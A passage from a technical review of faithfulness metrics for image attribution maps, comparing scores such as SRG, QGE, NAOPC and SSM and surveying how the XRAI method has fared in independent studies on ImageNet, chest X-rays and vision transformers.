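All the set-ups remove superpixels from the same 100 photographs and average a method's pixel values within each superpixel, which could bias them in the same direction. Blücher and colleagues' final comparison, for example, used 25 superpixels, the standard ResNet50 and simple inpainting.

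| Method | How it works | SRG |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, same inpainting as the test | average effect of a superpixel over many combinations | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, mean colour | the same, with a different replacement | 0.40 |
| LRP | passes the score back through the layers | 0.35 |
| PredDiff, same inpainting | removes one superpixel from the full image | 0.33 |
| Gradient sensitivity | slope at the image | 0.25 |
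| ArchAttribute, same inpainting | adds one superpixel to an empty image | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | slopes along a path from a baseline | 0.23 |
| Gradient × input | slope times pixel value | 0.05 |

The top-ranked method, Shapley values, removes superpixels and records the class probability, as the test does. Blücher and colleagues checked whether it led because both filled the removed superpixels with the same replacement, and found that it still came first with the mean colour. The shared replacement is therefore not the only reason for its lead, but the method and the test still both remove superpixels.

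The lead also depends on the test. When a diffusion model filled the gaps and only MRG was used, LRP scored 0.21, between two versions of Shapley values that scored 0.22 and 0.20.

Adding the gains makes the ranking steadier partly by hiding real differences between the two orders, such as how they respond to redundant and joint evidence. An SRG of 0.30 could come from a gain of 0.15 under each order, or from 0.30 under one and zero under the other, so both areas are worth publishing along with SRG.

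### Changing the winner through the settings

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, tested how far someone could deliberately change a result using only settings from other papers. They varied the number of pixels removed per step, what replaced them (two kinds of noise, or blur) and whether the attributions were normalised, which gives 18 combinations. They compared LRP, gradient sensitivity (saliency) and KernelSHAP, another version of SHAP, by the area under the MoRF curve, where lower is better.

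On MNIST, replacing pixels with uniform noise gave areas of 20.23 for saliency, 23.94 for KernelSHAP and 25.19 for LRP, where lower is better. Switching to blur moved LRP from last place to first, with areas of 19.31 for LRP, 22.96 for saliency and 24.87 for KernelSHAP.

They then searched the combinations for settings that would favour a chosen method over the other two. On PneumoniaMNIST, a collection of small chest X-rays, they could do this for any of the three methods. LRP won with the ordinary settings, so the table lists changed settings only for the other two methods.

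| Settings | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | **21.31** | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour saliency | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

Wickstrøm and colleagues also report large changes in the scores of individual methods, such as a fall from 25.20 to 7.86 for LRP on MNIST. These are harder to interpret than changes in rank because each score is an area that seems to grow with the number of steps. Removing 56 pixels at a time instead of 28 halves the number of steps, which alone could halve the score. Changes in rank are better evidence because all three methods have the same settings in each comparison.

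On ImageNet, saliency ranked first under all the displayed settings, and the paper concludes that there is less room for manipulation there. Yet saliency had the worst average rank on ImageNet across all combinations. If both results are right, other combinations must have ranked it lower, so the displayed settings understate how much the ImageNet ranking can change. The search compared differences in raw area, which may not find the combination that changes the ranking.

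As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues rank the methods under every combination and average the ranks, an approach they call Mean Resilience Rank:

$$r_m = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} \frac{R_m(a)}{M}$$

Here $A$ is the set of combinations, $M$ is the number of methods and $R_m(a)$ is the rank of method $m$ under combination $a$, starting at 0 for the best. Over all four datasets, LRP scored 0.29 (standard deviation 0.14), KernelSHAP 0.31 (0.31) and saliency 0.41 (0.30). Given these standard deviations, LRP and KernelSHAP are effectively tied.

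Averaging makes it harder to make a method look good by choosing one convenient setting, but researchers still have to choose which settings to include. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen set could make manipulation easier. A setting that severely disrupts the network also gets as much weight as one that barely affects it. Because ranks are relative, adding a fourth method can change the scores of the other three. The approach is most useful for checking whether a method claimed to be best also wins under other common settings.

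### Comparing a score with other possible orders

A MoRF or LeRF area on its own doesn't show whether a map is good for its image. An area of 0.5 may be close to the best possible on one photograph and no better than chance on another. At the 2025 AAAI conference, Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, proposed comparing each map with its own ranking turned upside down. Their Quality Gap Estimate (QGE) is

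$$\mathrm{QGE} = q(e) - q(e_{\text{inv}})$$

where $q$ is any quality score, $e$ is the map and $e_{\text{inv}}$ is the map with its ranking inverted.

When QGE is applied to Pixel-Flipping, $q$ is the average class score as the test keeps progressively more of the top features, which amounts to the LeRF area. Inverting the ranking turns this into the MoRF area. QGE is then $A_{\text{LeRF}} - A_{\text{MoRF}}$, the same quantity as SRG, although the two groups started from different questions. QGE is more general because it also works with localisation scores and other measures.

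Eiras-Franco and colleagues tested QGE on two small tables of data, where they could score every possible ranking of the features (3,628,800 rankings for 10 features). They report that QGE centres on zero, so a positive value means better than average. This follows from the definition, because inverting a ranking only changes the sign of its QGE, so each positive value has a matching negative one.

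A more informative result is how well QGE preserves the order given by the original score, with a rank correlation of 0.70 on one table and 0.74 on the other. Matching this by subtracting the average score of random rankings took more than six random rankings. On ImageNet, QGE also did better than using a single random ranking, raising the correlation by 0.11 to 0.15 with superpixels but only by 0.02 to 0.04 with single pixels.

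This comparison puts random rankings at an unnecessary disadvantage. Subtracting the same number from every map's score can't change the maps' order, so the order must have been lost by drawing new random rankings for each map. Tomsett and colleagues used one fixed set of 100 random orders for every map of an image. This preserves the maps' order exactly, and the extra computation doesn't grow with the number of methods, whereas QGE needs an extra curve for every map.

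The stronger argument for QGE is its reliability. Eiras-Franco and colleagues scored reliability from 0 to 1, based on whether scores and rankings stay steady under small disturbances to the input or model and change under large ones. For Pixel-Flipping on ImageNet, QGE scored 0.85, while subtracting one random ranking scored 0.63. This is consistent with Blücher and colleagues, who found the same difference to be stable.

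Comparing maps of different models requires more than a zero point, because the range of possible scores also differs. On one of the small tables, the standard deviation of the score over all rankings was 0.191 for a fully trained network and 0.001 for an untrained one. Even a perfect map of the untrained network could hardly beat a random map. Normalised AOPC deals with this by rescaling the score between the worst and best values that any order could achieve for the same model and image:

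$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

Suppose a map of model 1 has an AOPC of 0.40 in a possible range of 0.10 to 0.50, and a map of model 2 has 0.50 in a range of 0.20 to 0.80. The second map has the higher raw score, but the first has the higher normalised score, 0.75 against 0.50. Normalising never changes the ranking of maps for one model and one image. It can change a ranking averaged over many images, because it gives more weight to images with a narrow range.

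With a fixed replacement, the class score depends only on which features are missing, so an exact search for the two limits needs one run of the network for each subset of features. That is 1,024 runs for 10 features and about 34 million for 25 superpixels, so larger problems require an approximate search. The order with the highest AOPC may also score well because its removals confuse the network rather than because they remove real evidence, which would make a faithful map look worse than it is.

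### Tests that choose different settings for one method

Researchers also use these scores to tune an attribution method, and the best settings can differ between tests. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (Maeß, Montavon and colleagues, 2025) studies this without removing pixels. For one image, it uses a table with a row for every pixel and a column for every class. Each column contains the map for that class, divided by the map's total.

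The singular values of this table, $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$, measure how strongly it amplifies independent patterns of class scores. A small $\sigma_1$ limits how much noise the maps can contain, which the paper treats as stability. Large values overall allow the maps for different classes to differ, which it treats as sensitivity. The combined score is

$$\mathrm{SSM} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}}{\sigma_1}$$

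Its lowest possible value is 1, which it has when every class has the same map.

Maeß and colleagues varied the LRP parameter $\gamma$, which gives extra weight to positive contributions. Raising it removes noise but makes the maps for different classes more alike. For VGG16 on ImageNet, SSM was best at a $\gamma$ of 0.04, while Pixel-Flipping over the first 5% of the pixels was best at 0.3. The paper uses the map at 0.3 as its example of one that is smooth but may fail to distinguish between classes. Pixel-Flipping can miss this failure because it tests one class at a time without comparing the maps for different classes.

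The best noise level for SmoothGrad also depended on the test. It was 0.32 under SSM, 0.1 under Pixel-Flipping and 0.03 under the entropy of the map, a measure of how widely its values are spread.

SSM avoids out-of-distribution images, but it can't replace a removal test. Suppose a method assigned each of 1,000 classes a different arbitrary pixel and put all of that class's attribution there. All the singular values would be 1 and SSM would be about 31.6, far above the best median of 1.31 on ImageNet, even though the maps would contain no information about what the network used.

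Klotz and colleagues found a similar split between consistency and faithfulness in aerial and satellite images. The results of faithfulness metrics, like those of occlusion and LIME, depended heavily on what replaced the removed pixels and on the layout of the scene. Localisation metrics were unreliable for classes that cover a large part of the image. The most consistent metrics tested robustness, meaning whether a map stays similar after a small change to the image, and randomisation, meaning whether it changes when the network's weights do. Both properties are useful, but a map can have them and still rank the wrong regions first.

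### A recent evaluation with two replacements

*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) introduced an attribution method for VMamba, a network that reads an image as sequences in four directions, and avoided some of these problems in testing it. Kakati and Puhan chose the method's settings on one set of ImageNet photographs and evaluated it on another, so they couldn't tune it to the test images. They also gave Integrated Gradients the same reference images as their own method, which removes one possible unfair advantage.

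When removed pixels were replaced with the mean colour, MambaLIFT had the highest Pixel-Flipping scores of the methods compared. It was significantly better than MambaLRP, a version of LRP for Mamba networks, on both sizes of VMamba. With blur instead, its advantage over MambaLRP disappeared. It was no worse than MambaLRP, within a set margin, on the smaller network and equivalent to it on the larger one.

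The abstract of the preprint, which is not yet peer reviewed, says that the advantage depends on the replacement. The mean-colour result alone would have suggested a clear win. The blur result doesn't prove that the two methods are equally faithful, because blur leaves some information in place and may make good and bad maps harder to tell apart. Reporting the score of a random removal order under each replacement would help separate these explanations by showing how much room each test had to detect a difference.

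## How XRAI has scored in tests by others, 2020 to 2026

Independent researchers have mostly tested XRAI on localisation. In the most thorough study, on chest X-rays, XRAI localised disease better than seven other attribution methods but failed a check of whether its maps depend on the network's learned weights. Few studies report Pixel-Flipping or deletion scores for XRAI. The chest X-ray study doesn't, and neither do the later comparisons of Integrated Gradients (IG) variants or a 2026 benchmark of vision transformers. XRAI's likely performance on those tests has to be inferred from similar methods.

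### Ties between pixels of the same region

XRAI gives the same rank to all the pixels it adds in one step, but many removal tests change a fixed number of pixels at a time. If a region covers 20% of a 224 × 224 image, a deletion test that changes 224 pixels per step needs about 45 steps to remove it, and the map doesn't determine which of its pixels go first. Software that sorts tied pixels by position removes the region from top to bottom, while a random order removes pixels scattered across the whole region from the first few steps.

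This choice can change the score considerably. Let the region cover a share $w$ of the image, and let the class score be $a$ before its removal and $b$ afterwards. If the score stays between these values, the region's part of the area under the curve satisfies

$$w\,b \;\leq\; \text{area} \;\leq\; w\,a$$

With $w = 0.2$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.3$, the area lies between 0.06 and 0.18. The tie rule alone could move the deletion score by up to 0.12, more than three times the gap between the best and worst methods in the original ResNet50 deletion results. Random holes could widen the range if the speckled picture scores below $b$.

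Removing one whole region per step avoids ties, but the points on the curve fall in different places for different maps. Breaking ties at random several times and averaging the results keeps the steps equal but takes more runs.

Larger steps also reduce the problem. *Smooth-edged Perturbations Improve Perturbation-based Image Explanations* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) tested segment-based maps with ten images per curve, from 0% to 100% removed, and broke ties in an "arbitrary deterministic order". Each step removes about 5.4 segments of the 7 × 7 grid, so the tie rule affects only the one segment that a step cuts through, about 2% of the image. But if the five top-ranked segments all disappear in the first step, their order doesn't affect the score.

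### Scattered pixels on deletion, compact regions on insertion

Under a simple model, XRAI's compact regions should score worse than scattered pixels in tests that remove pixels and better in tests that restore them. Suppose a network can use a 3 × 3 block of pixels only if all nine are intact. Removing 10% of the pixels at random spoils $1 - 0.9^9$, or 61%, of the blocks, whereas removing a connected region of the same size spoils little more than 10%. Restoring 10% of the pixels at random completes almost no blocks, but restoring a connected region of that size completes nearly 10%.

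Real networks tolerate some damage to a block, so the differences should be smaller. Still, if two maps mark equally relevant parts of an image, the map with scattered pixels should score better on deletion and the map with compact regions should score better on insertion. Compact regions should also score better on Performance Information Curves, partly because they compress into smaller files.

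*Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues) compares IG, which marks scattered pixels, with Grad-CAM, which marks connected areas, but does not test XRAI. The table gives its results on ImageNet for the predicted class, on a scale from 0 to 100. Lower is better for deletion, and higher is better for the other three metrics.

| Network | Method | Deletion | Insertion | SIC | AIC |
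|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | IG | 13.49 | 39.87 | 54.67 | 51.92 |
| ResNet101 | Grad-CAM | 13.97 | 48.14 | 76.91 | 74.36 |
| ConvNeXt | IG | 12.36 | 37.22 | 53.36 | 51.68 |
| ConvNeXt | Grad-CAM | 13.43 | 45.65 | 65.93 | 75.64 |
| DenseNet201 | IG | 13.26 | 37.58 | 54.59 | 54.74 |
| DenseNet201 | Grad-CAM | 13.61 | 51.09 | 75.62 | 74.22 |

The results go in the expected direction on all three networks, but IG leads on deletion by about 1 point or less, while Grad-CAM leads on insertion by 8 to 14 points. Guided IG also highlights scattered pixels, but its deletion score on ResNet101 was 14.18, slightly worse than Grad-CAM's.

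Barkan and colleagues explain the deletion result differently, arguing that coarse maps also cover irrelevant pixels, and that removing these uses up steps without lowering the score. Results from their own method support this. On ResNet101, switching from a 7 × 7 layer to a 14 × 14 layer improved deletion from 12.82 to 10.32 but worsened insertion from 48.05 to 46.82. On a vision transformer, where both layers have the same resolution, the later layer did better on both tests. If this explanation is right, XRAI may lose less on deletion than Grad-CAM, because its segments can follow an object's outline closely.

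Other results show that regions can do well on deletion. *Less is More* (2025) introduced a method that selects a small set of regions by querying the model. The paper reports a 34.5% better deletion score and a 47.0% better insertion score than HSIC attribution, which scores patches. XRAI might not do as well, because it ranks its regions by gradients.

PIC can mean either Performance Information Curve or Percentage Increase in Confidence. In their tables, Barkan and colleagues use it for the second, which is the share of images for which the model becomes more confident when given only the highlighted part. Grad-CAM's PIC of 36.69 on ResNet101 is therefore a different measure from its areas of 76.91 and 74.36 under the two Performance Information Curves.

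### Comparisons of later IG variants

Papers on later versions of IG provide few independent AIC and SIC scores for XRAI because they tend to compare only pixel-level methods. Yang and colleagues did not test XRAI, and neither did *Strengthening Interpretability* (2024). The 2024 paper tested IG and Blur IG on ten networks, with and without the IDGI correction, and also reported insertion scores. It left out Guided IG because of the computation required.

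Independent scores matter because a method's lead can disappear in another group's set-up. Guided IG, for example, scored higher than IG on Inception in the paper that introduced it, but lower on InceptionV3 in the tests by Yang and colleagues, where the SIC areas were 0.061 for Guided IG and 0.087 for IG. The two groups used different versions of the network and different settings, so both results could be correct. XRAI's much larger lead over IG may well hold up under similar changes, but these papers do not include that test.

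### Chest X-rays

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) compared eight attribution methods on two public collections of chest X-rays. One has 10,675 images, some showing a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and the other has 14,863 images, some showing pneumonia. The researchers trained two kinds of network, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121, to detect each condition.

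They measured localisation by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the area marked by annotators, and recall is the share of that area that the map highlights. They also used SSIM to measure how similar the maps were for two separately trained InceptionV3 networks (repeatability) and for an InceptionV3 and a DenseNet121 (reproducibility). SSIM is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps with no common structure.

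For comparison, they used networks trained specifically to locate the disease and an "average mask". This mask is the average of the annotated areas from other patients and is the same for every X-ray.

| Measure | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation, XRAI | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Localisation, average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Localisation, trained locator | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Repeatability, XRAI | 0.643 | 0.836 |
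| Repeatability, trained locator | 0.976 | 0.802 |
| Reproducibility, XRAI | 0.487 | 0.754 |

XRAI had the best score of the eight methods on all three measures in both collections. It was also the only one to localise significantly better than the average mask, which doesn't use the patient's X-ray. IG did significantly worse than that mask on pneumothorax, although Google recommends IG over XRAI for X-rays. On retina images, however, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that plain IG did better than XRAI, with a black baseline and, by a smaller margin, with black and white baselines.

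These localisation scores are weak evidence of faithfulness. Arun and colleagues note that a chest tube in an X-ray implies a collapsed lung, but much of the tube may lie outside the annotated area. If a network relied on the tube, a faithful map would mark it and score poorly.

### The failed weight test

Arun and colleagues also replaced InceptionV3's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. A method passed if its map for the fully randomised network was less similar to the original map than maps for different X-rays were to each other, averaged over 50 random pairs. XRAI and IG failed on both collections, while Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and a combination of the two passed on both.

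They conclude that XRAI's maps are invariant to the trained weights, but another of their results contradicts this. On both collections, XRAI localised disease significantly better with the trained network than with a randomised one, so randomising the weights must have changed its maps.

The threshold is probably too strict for XRAI, because its segment outlines differ between X-rays but don't depend on the weights. Even if randomising the weights completely reshuffled the ranking, the unchanged outlines could keep the similarity above the threshold. Assigning random scores to XRAI's segments for the same X-ray would give a fairer threshold. IG may have failed for a related reason, because it multiplies gradients by each pixel's distance from the baseline, which leaves traces of the image in the map.

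The same outlines also raise XRAI's repeatability. XRAI divides an X-ray into the same segments for two separately trained networks, so their maps will look somewhat similar even if the networks rely on different regions. XRAI's repeatability of 0.836 on pneumonia, higher than the trained locator's, may partly result from this, and the random-score control would show how much.

A tuberculosis study, *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, compared XRAI and Grad-CAM by eye on ten chest X-rays that its network had flagged as abnormal, five correctly and five incorrectly. The two methods mostly highlighted similar regions, but the highlighting sometimes differed in extent and intensity. This agreement can't establish which map is more faithful when the two differ.

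### Objects, indoor scenes and landscapes

The kind of photograph affects whether XRAI or Grad-CAM does better. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023) showed people only the parts of a photograph that XRAI or Grad-CAM ranked highest and asked them to classify it. They measured errors and reaction times, collected ratings of the maps in a separate experiment, and gave the same image parts to the ResNet that the maps explained.

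Results were largely the same for people and the network. XRAI's selections worked well for objects but poorly for indoor scenes and landscapes, and the reverse was true of Grad-CAM's. The network's part of the experiment resembles a single point on an insertion curve, so it is closer to a removal test than the localisation studies are.

A plausible reason is that a lighthouse has a clear outline and contains most of the evidence for its class, so a few segments can cover it. A desert is recognisable from the overall scene, which a few dense segments may not capture. Most ImageNet photographs show objects, so XRAI's results on ImageNet may overstate how well it would do on scenes.

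### Separating the segments from the attributions

XRAI combines IG with a segmentation, so a good score could be due to either. The SIC results in the Guided IG paper suggest that it is mainly due to the segmentation, but XRAI's developers produced those results, and the test may favour compact regions.

*Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography* kept XRAI's segmentation and changed the attributions. The study's network detected whether a lung scan used a contrast agent, a substance that makes blood vessels more visible. The researchers ran a removal test on the pixel-level attributions before grouping pixels into regions, and measured the area between the accuracy curves for the two removal orders. A larger area is better, and a random order scores 0.00.

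| Attributions | Signed values | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| IG, black and white baselines | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The version of IG that XRAI uses did no better than random until the researchers took absolute values of its attributions. They infer that pixels with negative values were evidence for the correct prediction. If so, averaging signed values over a region would cancel real evidence, and XRAI could rank an important region low. When they grouped the attributions into XRAI regions and compared these with experts' outlines, absolute values again did at least as well as signed values for all but one method. They did not run the removal test on the regions, so the study identifies a risk for XRAI but does not measure its effect on faithfulness.

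Pihlgren and Främling instead kept the attribution calculation the same and changed the segments. They hid random sets of segments in 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using masks with soft edges, and scored the maps by symmetric relevance gain (the LeRF area minus the MoRF area). They compared a square grid with SLIC, which groups nearby pixels of similar colour. For each, they tested maps with one value per segment and maps that blend the values of nearby segments to give each pixel its own value. The table shows percentages averaged over three convolutional networks and several sampling schemes. PDA, or prediction difference analysis, scores a segment by how much the output falls, on average, when that segment is hidden.

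| Attribution calculation | Grid, per segment | Grid, per pixel | SLIC, per segment | SLIC, per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDA | 14.9 | 16.5 | 17.1 | 17.6 |
| LIME | 15.0 | 16.8 | 17.4 | 18.2 |
| SHAP | 14.6 | 16.7 | 17.5 | 18.3 |
| RISE | 15.8 | 17.8 | 18.0 | 18.8 |

Segments that follow colour beat the grid in every comparison, by 2.2 to 2.9 points when each segment has one value. The choice among the four calculations makes less difference, at most 1.3 points within a column. The advantage over the grid, found in a test that doesn't measure file size, supports XRAI's use of colour segments.

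Values per pixel also scored higher than values per segment every time. The pixel values here are blends of segment values, not separate measurements of each pixel, so this doesn't show that IG's pixel values are better than XRAI's regions. The gain comes from replacing flat regions with a gradual ranking, which breaks ties and lets the edge of a strong segment rank below the centre of a weaker one. XRAI's regions are flat too, so it may lose some points in pixel-level tests for the same reason. The loss would probably be small, since the gain was only 0.5 to 0.8 points with SLIC segments. A simple way to check would be to break XRAI's ties with a smoothed version of its IG values.

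### Vision transformers

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 attribution methods on eight networks, including several kinds of vision transformer. The methods included IG, Grad-CAM, RISE and LIME, but not XRAI. The faithfulness measures also differed from Pixel-Flipping and deletion, and one of them, faithfulness correlation, barely distinguished between the methods.

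They found that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers. Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ localised objects well by bounding boxes on convolutional networks and most transformers, but did poorly on transformers with linear attention, which needs less computation than standard attention. Tests with more precise object masks showed that the good bounding-box scores were largely due to a measure that was too easy to satisfy. XRAI's results on convolutional networks are therefore weak evidence of how it would do on transformers.

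XRAI could have trouble with Swin, a transformer that processes an image in local windows. Nishankar and colleagues write that these windows can leave artefacts in gradient-based maps, aligned with the window edges. XRAI would average them over segments based on colour rather than on the windows. This might smooth the artefacts out, but a segment mostly inside one affected window would keep the error.
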